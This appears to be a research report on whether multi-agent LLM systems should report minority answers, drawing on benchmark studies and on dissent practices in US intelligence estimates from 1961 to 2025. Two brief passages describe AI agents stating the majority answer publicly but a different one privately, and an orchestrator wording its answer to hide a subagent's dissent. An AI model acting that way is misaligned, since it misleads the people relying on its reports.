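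Using different models helps only under some conditions. Chen found that when the members of a mixed team of three were about equally accurate, the team beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When accuracy varied, weaker models outvoted stronger ones, and on harder questions teams of three scored on average 10 points below their best member. Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations.

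### What the counts show

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of correct dissenters. Its teams consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different role, such as "Rigorous Auditor". The agents answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first alone and then in two rounds of debate. After the debate, the agents were split 2:1 on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%). This rate was lowest on questions about what a pronoun refers to (14.0%) and highest on common-sense questions (47.0%).

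These agents weren't independent, even though the 25.5% rate is close to what the simple arithmetic predicts for independent agents that are right three quarters of the time. All of them were wrong on 15.7% of questions. Independent agents would all be wrong that often only if each were right 46% of the time, and the majority vote could not then have scored 74.3%. Debate may have made the agents' errors overlap more. It also affects the count of dissenters, since an agent that started with the right answer and gave way is no longer counted as one. He et al. do not explain how they sampled the questions, so neither the split rate nor the 25.5% is a reliable estimate for the benchmarks as a whole.

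*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that give a somewhat lower rate for smaller models. Three agents answered questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. Based on the paper's figures, an agent was right when the vote was wrong on roughly 18% of contested TriviaQA questions and 20% of contested MuSiQue questions. The vote was right on 44% of the contested TriviaQA questions, and no agent was right on the remaining 38%, so the majority may be wrong even when the dissenting agent is also wrong.

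*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested four agents on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The agents ran the same model but worked in different ways. One revised its answer in response to a critic, one planned in steps, one generated eight candidates and selected among them, and one reasoned straight through. With Gemini 3 Flash, more agents backed a wrong answer than the right one on 170 questions, about 14% of those on which the agents disagreed. When all four agreed, they were right only 52.6% of the time, so agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct on questions this hard.

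### Picking out the correct dissenters

In the study by He and colleagues, an orchestrator that adopted the dissenters' answer whenever they were right would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. The researchers trained a classifier, a small statistical model rather than a language model, to recognise these cases from 22 features of the debate. These included how many endorsements each side's reasoning received, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and scores that GPT-4o gave the reasoning. The classifier overturned the majority only when its estimate passed a threshold. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 1.71 points. The researchers tuned the threshold for each benchmark on the same predictions they then scored, so this gain is probably somewhat overstated. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points.

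GPT-4o also served as an LLM judge, ruling on the answer after reading the full debate. It made 70 correct reversals but 94 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

AgentAuditor, the system built by Yang and colleagues, compares only the evidence at the points where lines of reasoning diverge. It works in four steps:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings into a tree, so that agents share a branch for as long as their reasoning matches.
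3. At each fork, it gives a language model, the auditor, the shared reasoning and the next few steps on each branch.
4. The auditor chooses the better-supported branch and continues down the tree to an answer.

In one problem about ordering pizza, two of the three agents made different mistakes. One added up slices from pies cut into different numbers of pieces, and the other counted one person too many. Both solutions read smoothly, but the errors were easy to see at the points where the agents' reasoning diverged. The researchers also trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer, so that it would not simply choose the branch with more agents.

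PoTRE's synthesis step reads each agent's answer and reasoning and selects one answer, without using such a tree. Kankariya and Arık found that it recovered between 22% (46 of 209) and 41% (58 of 140) of the correct answers that had lost the vote, depending on the model. For Gemini 3 Flash, changing the instructions moved the rate between 25% and 34%. However, the step needed some agreement among the agents. When all four agents gave different answers, one of them was right 20.7% of the time, but the final answer was right only 5.8% of the time.

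The table shows how often each method recovered a correct minority answer and how often it lost a correct majority one.

| Study | Method | Questions | Correct minorities recovered | Correct majorities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Classifier | Six benchmarks | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| He and colleagues | LLM judge | Six benchmarks | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | AgentAuditor | School maths (GSM8K) | 65.4% | 2.7% |
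| Yang and colleagues | LLM judge | School maths (GSM8K) | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | AgentAuditor | Competition maths (AMC) | 81.8% | 8.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLM judge | Competition maths (AMC) | 72.7% | 16.7% |
| Kankariya and Arık | PoTRE synthesis | Humanity's Last Exam | 22.0% to 41.4% | Not reported |

The rates are not strictly comparable between studies. He et al. count only 2:1 splits and assume the majority was right whenever the minority was wrong, although on some questions both could be wrong. Yang et al. do not report the number of cases behind their percentages.

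### Why LLM judges look good in one study and bad in another

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered 40% of correct minority answers, close to PoTRE's best rate, but still lowered accuracy. Neither PoTRE's recovery rate nor the "net accuracy gain" calculated from it accounts for any correct majorities that the synthesis step overturned. PoTRE beat its best single agent overall, by 1.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that is a different comparison.

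A judge also needs more skill than one might expect, because correct majorities outnumber correct minorities. Let m be the share of splits in which the minority is right, r the share of those that the judge overturns, and w the share of correct majorities that it overturns by mistake. Overturning raises accuracy only if:

m × r > (1 − m) × w

When m is 25.5%, r must be at least 2.9 times w. GPT-4o's ratio was about 2.2, so it could somewhat tell good dissents from bad ones, but not well enough to be given the final decision. The classifier's ratio was about 13 because it overturned few majorities and was usually right when it did.

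He and colleagues blame the judge's failure on blind spots that it shares with the debating agents. Shared blind spots could explain why GPT-4o sided with the majority against 105 correct minorities. They are a weaker explanation for the 94 correct majorities that GPT-4o overturned, because a judge with the majority's blind spots should side with the majority. Those reversals look more like cases where a persuasive but mistaken argument swayed the judge.

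On TriviaQA, the LLM judge tested by Yang and colleagues also seems to have overridden the majority too readily. It recovered slightly more correct minority answers than the trained auditor (53.0% against 47.7%), but it overrode the vote on 45.7% of contested questions, compared with the auditor's 25.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.5% with the judge and rose to 63.4% with the auditor. An untrained auditor that saw the same forks reached 60.9%, so most of the trained auditor's improvement on these questions came from training on known answers. On school maths, the judge had the opposite problem and recovered only 6.7% of correct minority answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models tend to favour the branch with more support, though they did not isolate this as the cause.

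### Overturning a majority and reporting a minority

If wrongly reversing an answer is as harmful as wrongly keeping it, an orchestrator should reverse only when the dissenter is more likely to be right than the majority. A dissenter that is right in a quarter of splits falls well short of that standard. According to He and colleagues, always siding with the minority would have lowered their teams' accuracy by 19 points.

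Reporting a dissent leaves the answer in place, so it needs less evidence. It is worthwhile when:

m × B > C

Here m is the chance that the dissent is right, B is what the reader gains by learning of a correct one, and C is the cost of reading and checking it. If m is 25.5%, the dissent is worth reporting when B is at least about four times C. Suppose a borehole at the factory's paint shop costs $5,000 and could reveal contamination that costs $400,000 to clean up. The simple arithmetic gives a lone dissenter among five a 7% chance of being right. Even if the fifth subagent's chance were that low, the expected saving would be $28,000. The orchestrator should therefore tell the buyer about the survey, but it can still write that the land is probably clean.

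The argument holds only if the reader can act on the dissent, for example by drilling a borehole or reading the document behind it. It also doesn't justify giving every dissent the same prominence. An orchestrator that reported every split in the *Minority Sentinel* study would have attached a dissent to two answers in five, and about three quarters of those dissents would have been wrong. Readers who repeatedly check dissents and find them wrong may stop checking.

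A judge that is too unreliable to overturn the majority could still help an orchestrator decide which dissents to put beside the main answer and which to put further down. The minority was right in 43% of the splits where GPT-4o ruled against the majority (70 of 164) and in 20% of those where it ruled for the majority (105 of 522). The dissents placed further down would still include more than half of the correct ones, so dropping them would be a mistake.

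### Questions without an answer key

All these rates come from questions with checkable answers, and the form of a question can change them greatly. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. At least one model answered each multiple-choice question correctly, but when the options were removed, 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%) had no correct answer from any model. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how often a team contains a correct dissenter, partly because an agent can guess the right option.

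Forecasting is closer to the work of a research team, since nobody knows the answer when the agents give theirs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 the paper cites for human forecasters. Agreement among the three models is thus only slightly stronger evidence than one model's forecast.

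Many research questions have no single correct answer. Kankariya and Arık point out that voting is poorly defined for long professional answers because no two are the same. For these answers, PoTRE merges the agents' arguments instead of choosing one. A dissent on such a question may be about how much weight a risk deserves, or it may be right about one part of the question and wrong about another. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong can't measure how often such a dissent is valuable.

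The agents in these benchmarks also usually work on the same question with the same material, so their answers resemble repeated measurements of one thing. When subagents investigate different sources, counting their votes can mislead. In the factory example, whether each of the other four would have reported clean land even if there were solvent beneath the paint shop matters more than the vote count. The second subagent probably would have, because the 2019 assessors took no samples there, so its report is almost no evidence against the 1991 survey. The groundwater tests are stronger evidence if the wells lie where solvent from the paint shop would have spread, which the orchestrator can check on a map.

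## How have intelligence estimates recorded minority judgments?

US intelligence agencies have reported dissents without adopting them since the early 1950s. A joint estimate contains one main judgment, and an agency that disagrees can have its own view printed alongside that judgment. The practice has preserved both wrong and right dissents. It has worked poorly when no agency was willing to press the dissenters' case.

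### From footnotes to alternative views

In 1950 the Director of Central Intelligence, Walter Bedell Smith, set up a board to draft national estimates. The finished text was the Director's, but the heads of the other intelligence agencies reviewed each draft. An agency head who couldn't accept a sentence could argue for a change or "take a footnote". The footnote, attached to the disputed sentence, named the dissenting agency and gave its view in its own words.

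A footnote works well for disputing a number but leaves little room for a rival argument. Over the following decades, longer dissents moved into the main text as "alternative views", as the State Department's did over Iraq in 2002. The old word survived as jargon for these passages, and the Congressional Research Service puts "footnotes" in quotation marks when describing them.

The right to dissent has mostly belonged to agencies rather than individual analysts. An analyst who disagrees with colleagues has to persuade their own agency first, and if that fails, the other agencies may never hear the objection. A finding in an AI system can be lost in a similar way at the handoff, before anyone compares the reports.

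### What the law and Directive 203 require

Congress reorganised US intelligence in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, which dates from that reform, requires the Council's estimates to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", meaning its agencies. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service quoted the law as requiring such views only when the Council considers them appropriate, but the current text has no such condition.

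A broader provision of the U.S. Code covers all analysis. It makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies weigh any substantial difference in judgment, tell policymakers about it and record it in the finished analysis. Under this wording, an agency could weigh an objection carefully, reject it for good reasons and still break the rule by leaving it out of the analysis.

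The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned these duties into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Four of the directive's nine standards for analysts concern disagreement, and the table applies them to the invented factory purchase.

| Standard | What it asks of analysts | In the factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses and identify what evidence would make them more or less likely | Consider that solvent may remain under the paint shop, and suggest a borehole |
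| Clear argumentation | Acknowledge significant contrary information | Mention the 1991 survey |
| Change and consistency | Bring significant differences in judgment to the reader's attention | Report that one subagent disagrees with the other four |
| Accuracy | Make difficult judgments even at the risk of being wrong | Write "probably clean" instead of only recommending routine checks |

Analysing alternatives is different from reporting a dissent. A single author can think of a rival explanation, assess it and reject it, but a dissent means that someone has looked at the evidence and believes the rival explanation. An estimate could therefore discuss several alternatives without revealing that one of the agencies thinks one of them is true.

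Neither the directive nor these parts of the law specify who words a dissent or where it appears. They also leave room for argument about which differences are "substantial" or "significant", and the people drafting the majority view will often be the first to decide.

The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* section bars the official who reviews finished analysis from helping to produce it. Reviews should check, among other things, whether the analysis includes alternatives where appropriate. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can also go to an ombuds, who handles such complaints confidentially. According to ODNI, analysts from other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential.

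Such rules can lapse. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* traces many of the post-2004 measures to experiments in the 1970s. Many of those experiments disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after September 11 and the Iraq war.

### Does coordination blur a judgment or test it?

Critics have long complained that coordination, the negotiation over an estimate's text, produces language too vague to be useful. Suppose one agency believes a country has 20 missile launchers and another believes it has 120. Both could accept the phrase "a substantial and growing force", but the reader wouldn't learn either figure or how widely the agencies disagreed.

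*When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, recounts that White House staff used to write parodies of intelligence analysis, including one that judged "with strong confidence" that China was a large and important country in East Asia. The article proposes letting analysts send policymakers their personal views without coordination or review.

In defence of coordination, the Congressional Research Service argues that estimates at least require analysts to confront and describe their differences. An objector has to identify the sentence that is wrong and the evidence against it, and an agency that knows a source well can warn the others that it is weak. A personal view written without coordination avoids the blurring that negotiation can cause, but it also misses this test, so its reader cannot tell whether anyone has a good answer to it.

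Both arguments rest mainly on the experience of people who have worked with estimates, and both can be true of the same meeting. The most important factor is probably whether the participants have to agree on one text. If they do, the easiest solution is a sentence too weak for anyone to reject. If an agency can print a dissent, the majority can keep its sentence precise, and the two sides can concentrate on what they dispute.

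### The missile footnotes of 1961

In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Analysts had little direct evidence of how many the Soviets had deployed. In June 1961, NIE 11-8-61 estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 working launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 120. The Army and Navy also dissented because they believed there were only a few.

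That summer, satellite photographs covered many of the suspected sites and showed little. A new estimate in September, NIE 11-8/1-61, cut the main figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. Later evidence indicated that the Soviet Union had about four in service.

The Air Force was wrong both times, the second time after seeing the photographs. But the main estimate was also too high both times, and of the June dissents, the Army and Navy's was closest to the truth. A rule that admitted only well-supported dissents might have excluded it, since nobody could prove in June that the launchers did not exist. The printed range, from a few launchers to 120, gave readers a fair idea of how uncertain the agencies were.

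The footnotes named the agency behind each dissent, so readers could also consider its interests. A large Soviet missile force strengthened the case for Air Force bombers and missiles, while a small one helped the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. All three services had an interest in the answer, so knowing their interests could not show which was right, but it did give readers a reason to check the evidence behind each figure. Over time, the names let readers see which agency kept guessing high.

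Recording the Air Force's view did little harm to the estimate. The main figure stayed in place, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Cold War estimates of Soviet strategic forces gave planners and arms negotiators an agreed set of numbers. The dispute ended in 1961 because satellites provided better evidence, not because the debate improved. A borehole at the paint shop would similarly settle the question for the factory's buyer.

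### The missing dissent on Vietnam

In 1967 the CIA and the US military command in Saigon disagreed about the size of the enemy force in South Vietnam. The command's total was just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the true figure might be about twice that.

Much of the difference came from part-time village militia, which the Americans called self-defence forces. The command argued that the militia were poorly armed, seldom left their villages and did not belong in a count of military strength. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. Both positions were defensible, and an estimate could have included totals with and without the militia.

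The command also worried about publicity. In a cable that August, its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, warned that including the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The command had been telling the press about 299,000, and Abrams expected reporters to draw a gloomy conclusion from the increase.

After months of argument, George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, reached a deal in Saigon in September that the estimate would describe the militia in words but leave them out of the numbers. The final text of November 1967, SNIE 14.3-67, put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000, listed political organisers separately and included no dissent. Less than three months later, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, and the CIA reopened the question of numbers. The offensive made the low total much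 harder to defend, though it did not prove Adams's figure right.

Footnotes were for agencies that disagreed with the text of the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, who also ran the CIA. Once Helms accepted the deal, no agency was left to file a dissent on Adams's behalf. The CIA could have kept a higher total in the main text and let the military dissent in a footnote. Instead, the two sides agreed on a definition that kept their disagreement out of the estimate.

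An orchestrator can make the same mistake without stating anything false. It might write that "all areas sampled in 2019 are clean", which every subagent could accept. The sentence excludes the paint shop, and the buyer cannot tell that the orchestrator chose that wording to avoid a dispute.

### A minority view on China

The National Intelligence Council's more recent *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) did print its dissent. It is an Intelligence Community Assessment, which is less formal than a National Intelligence Estimate but also states the agencies' joint judgment. The Council's officer for cyber issues oversaw its preparation but disagreed with its conclusion on China, and had to record that disagreement as a dissent.

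The majority concluded that China had considered trying to change the outcome of the presidential election but had not done so. PBS's *Fact-checking Trump's address on China* notes that the majority had high confidence in this conclusion. The cyber officer believed, with moderate confidence, that China had taken some steps to undermine Donald Trump's re-election, mainly through social media and official statements.

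The short minority view explained that the officer gave more weight to signs that Beijing wanted Trump to lose. The Washington Examiner's *Minority view in intelligence assessment argues China meddled in 2020* quotes this explanation. The minority view also recorded that both sides thought China was mainly trying to counter policies hostile to it, and that neither had any information that China had tried to interfere with the voting process. The assessment mentioned the disagreement in its key judgments, the summary at the front, and gave the officer's reasons in the section on China.

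Part of the dispute was about how to classify China's activity. Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove* that some analysts saw it as a general effort to shape US policy, while others saw it as low-level election influence. New evidence might not have settled that question. A reader who knew only that one official "disagreed on China" could have imagined a much larger split.

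### What the released emails add

In July 2026 the White House released records that show how the dissent came about. *The Trump dump* (Wark, 2026) describes an email exchange from late summer 2020 in which the agencies tried to agree on wording. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it had positive evidence that China probably did not intend to interfere. The Council's election threat team wanted to mention online videos from unidentified pro-China accounts that attacked Trump. Colleagues urged the team to write a "standalone dissent to the majority view".

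In an email that October, the head of the team told the other agencies of a plan to stop arguing and instead publish an alternative analysis with the cyber officer. IANS's *US spy agencies split over China election intel* (2026) quotes the analysis's main claim, that Beijing had taken "some low-level, exploratory steps" against Trump. In another email, the team's head complained of having spent political capital arguing with the CIA and FBI over two positions that were "not really that far apart".

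A separate memo let the dissenters publish without waiting for the majority, but a policymaker who read only the main analysis would have missed their dissent. The 2021 assessment avoided this problem by putting both views in one document.

Naming a dissenter shows who takes responsibility for the dissent, but it may not show how many others share it. John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence in 2020, sided with the minority, and in a letter of January 2021 he objected that naming only the cyber officer gave the false impression that no other analyst agreed. The emails support at least part of this complaint, since the head of the election threat team held much the same view.

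An ombudsman's review in 2021 found resistance to alternative analysis, inconsistent standards and attempts at politicisation "from above and below", according to Bower and colleagues. Some political appointees thought career analysts were playing down the threat from China, while the analysts thought the appointees were exaggerating it. The dissenters' views were published only after months of argument by two senior officials who had the standing to publish for themselves, and a junior analyst would probably have given up sooner.

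Trump cited the released records as evidence that officials had suppressed intelligence about China. Bower and colleagues reject the claim, noting that the assessment had included the minority's conclusions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* that the records add detail about China's collection of voter data but do not support Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Politicians can still quote a printed dissent selectively, but other people can check the quotation against what the dissenter wrote, which in this case included the statement that there was no sign of interference with the vote.

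### What a dissent requires of the institution

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council assessed that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Trump administration had claimed that it was, and used the claim to justify deporting alleged members under a 1798 wartime law. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, removed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

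Gabbard's office said the Director was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Critics called the dismissals themselves political, and Bower and colleagues present them as retaliation for an assessment that undermined the administration's position in court. One critic, Curlee, is a former CIA analyst who says the Trump White House fired her in 2025.

The Venezuela assessment included a partial dissent. FBI analysts accepted the main conclusion but thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The Council published this view, which was closer to the administration's, but doing so did not protect the leaders responsible for the majority judgment, who lost their posts.

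The law also gives members of the National Intelligence Council little protection. They must include the agencies' alternative views in their estimates, but under the U.S. Code they serve "at the pleasure of" the Director of National Intelligence, who can remove them over an unwelcome conclusion.

Joint estimates also depend on agencies taking part. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council during a dispute with Gabbard's office, according to Banco and Landay's *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on unnamed officials. The Council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of countries such as Iran and Russia. Five current and former officials said none of the Council's assessments since then had focused on the war in Iran.

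The CIA's spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the Council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments remained close to its historical level. Banco and Landay add in an updated version of their report that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments in recent months.

When agencies write separately, they can state their views plainly instead of softening them in negotiation. But they produce no joint judgment for a dissent to appear alongside, so a reader has to obtain both papers, notice that they conflict and work out why. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that policymakers could end up choosing which "lily pad to listen to".

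Analysts can also withhold dissent out of fear before coordination begins. One current and two former officials told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House. They did not say which subjects were affected, so the extent of the problem is unclear. If an estimate records no dissent, the agencies may agree, or the people who disagree may have decided that objecting is too risky. AI agents create the same ambiguity when they state the majority's answer publicly but give a different one privately.

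### Rules an AI system could borrow

An orchestrator could adopt three parts of this practice: the dissenter's own wording, attribution, and a place beside the disputed judgment. Modelled on the China minority view, the factory answer might read:

> The land is probably clean.
>
> **Minority view, from the subagent that read the seller's papers:** The buyer should not treat the land as clean. A 1991 survey found solvent beside the paint shop, and the papers contain no record of a clean-up. The groundwater tests are reassuring but do not show whether solvent remains in the soil. Confidence is moderate because the survey is old.

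The subagent should write this passage itself, within a word limit. The orchestrator can add a reply but should not edit the dissent, because a small change in wording can turn a specific objection into general caution. The subagent also needs to see the draft answer and the main evidence for it. Otherwise it could not comment on the groundwater tests, which another subagent examined. This small version of coordination also gives the dissenter a chance to withdraw an objection that the other evidence has resolved.

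Attribution has to work differently for AI. Readers can infer something about expertise, interests and past accuracy from the name "the Air Force", but not from "Subagent 5". A job title such as "environmental expert" could be worse, as the medical audit showed. Naming the material the subagent read is more useful. The answer should also include whether any other subagent examined that material and what it concluded, to avoid the problem Ratcliffe complained about.

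The dissent belongs next to the sentence it disputes, and any summary in the answer should mention it too. A link to the subagent's full report is useful for checking, but it doesn't replace stating the dissent in the answer.

These rules do not let a subagent insist on including its dissent, as an agency can. In 1967 the people responsible for the text agreed to leave the disputed number out, and Adams could not make them print it. An orchestrator that is free to drop a dissent has the same control over its answer as they had over the text. The system's designers would have to remove that choice, for instance by having ordinary software insert the subagent's passage after the orchestrator finishes writing.

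## What happened to the dissents on Iraq's weapons in 2002?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, just over a week before Congress voted to authorise a war. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no significant stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. Three dissents in the classified text of the estimate were closer to the truth than the majority view, but later versions shortened or omitted them.

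Two official inquiries traced what went wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported the committee's finding that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting". The second inquiry was by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) calls the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The report's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, gives the fullest account of the disputes.

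### Who dissented on what

| Question | Majority view | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? | Yes (moderate confidence) | State Department: at most a limited effort |
| What were Iraq's aluminium tubes for? | Centrifuges to enrich uranium | Energy Department and State Department: probably rockets |
| What were Iraq's small drones for? | Probably delivering biological agents | Air Force: mainly reconnaissance |
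| Did Iraq have biological weapons? | Yes (high confidence) | None |
| Did Iraq have chemical weapons? | Yes (high confidence) | None |

The list of dissenters is probably incomplete. The agencies wrote the estimate in only three weeks. A State Department analyst who disagreed with the majority about the drones never joined the Air Force's footnote. The analyst blamed the speed of the process when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked why.

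### Centrifuge parts or rocket bodies?

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. The rotor has to be strong, and its width and wall thickness affect how well it works. In March 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. They obtained samples when a shipment was seized on its way to Iraq.

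The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges. In their view, the alloy, dimensions, price and tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what a rocket needed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called use in rockets "highly unlikely", which made the CIA's analysts more confident.

The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket 81 millimetres wide. According to *Case Study*, the tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in this rocket in 1996, and were made of the same alloy. Iraq had declared its use of the alloy to international inspectors, and manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had also used it in rockets.

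The Energy Department had circulated a report with the Nasser's dimensions in August 2001, but the Army centre's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they never received it and did not know the dimensions. The CIA had treated the centre's opinion as independent expert support, even though those analysts lacked the most relevant fact. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser. The agency declined, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

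An Energy Department laboratory found that centrifuges built with the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War had four to five times the capacity of such a machine. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to produce one bomb a year, and the department thought a country was very unlikely to choose this route.

The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, not what was best. They pointed to two older designs with aluminium rotors, one of which Iraq had tried before the war. The Energy Department answered that this design had never worked beyond a pilot plant. It also disputed the arguments about precision and cost:

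- **Tolerances:** They looked too strict for rockets but were looser than centrifuges usually require. Engineers would also have had to modify the tubes substantially for centrifuge use, which made little sense if Iraq was paying for precision.
- **Price:** The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as high. An American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for tubes without the strict tolerances.

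The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for rockets, although Iraq had accepted less precise home-made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed much of this to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors. The tolerances were therefore a fair reason to question the tubes' purpose, but they did not outweigh an exact match with a known rocket.

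The CIA told senior policymakers that agencies disagreed about the tubes. It added that everyone agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, which was true but drew attention away from the dispute over what they were probably for. It also dismissed the rocket explanation as an Iraqi cover story. The commission concluded that, for some analysts, the centrifuge theory had become a hypothesis that "literally could not be disproved", because they counted contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception.

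### Three agencies agreed, but not on why

The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme but rejected the main evidence for it, the aluminium tubes. The department relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The CIA and the DIA considered this other evidence insufficient without the tubes.

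The table shows the positions of the four agencies that analysed intelligence from all sources.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | No |

Three of the four agencies supported the conclusion, but neither argument for it had a majority. The agencies split two to two over the tubes, and three of the four thought the remaining evidence too weak.

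The estimate attributed the nuclear judgment to "most agencies", which concealed this split and made the centrifuge theory look more popular among analysts than it was. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that the majority backing the theory included the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery, which collect intelligence but do not analyse evidence from all sources.

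The Energy Department's position was itself weak. The uranium reports were based on forged documents, and the department conceded it had no evidence that the magnets were for a nuclear programme. The officer in charge of the nuclear section questioned the department's reasoning at the coordination meeting and still could not follow it. An Energy Department analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, though the analyst also said there was no political pressure to agree.

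The medical agents in Zhu and colleagues' audit likewise chose the same answer for incompatible reasons. To find such a disagreement, an orchestrator would have to ask each subagent which evidence its conclusion depended on and whether it would still reach that conclusion without that evidence.

### How "we judge" disappeared

Three days after completing the classified estimate, the agencies published a white paper on the same subject. The paper had begun as a separate project in May 2002, after a White House meeting. When Congress requested an estimate in September, officials decided to declassify the estimate's key judgments and put them at the front of the paper.

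The Senate committee printed the two versions side by side. In these examples, BW means biological warfare and CW means chemical warfare.

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
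| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and two other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard, sarin" and two others |
| "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", followed by an estimate of 100 to 500 metric tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |

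The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings from which "we judge" or "we assess" disappeared. These words mark a claim as an inference, though they don't tell a reader how likely it is. The cut in the last row was arguably worse, because it removed the agencies' direct admission that they had little evidence.

The official who oversaw the white paper told the Senate committee that the editors removed "we" for "purely" stylistic reasons. Nobody had yet decided whether the paper would name the intelligence agencies as its author, so readers might not know who "we" were. The official also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was a judgment. But the editors could have removed the pronoun and kept the uncertainty. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases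 such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably".

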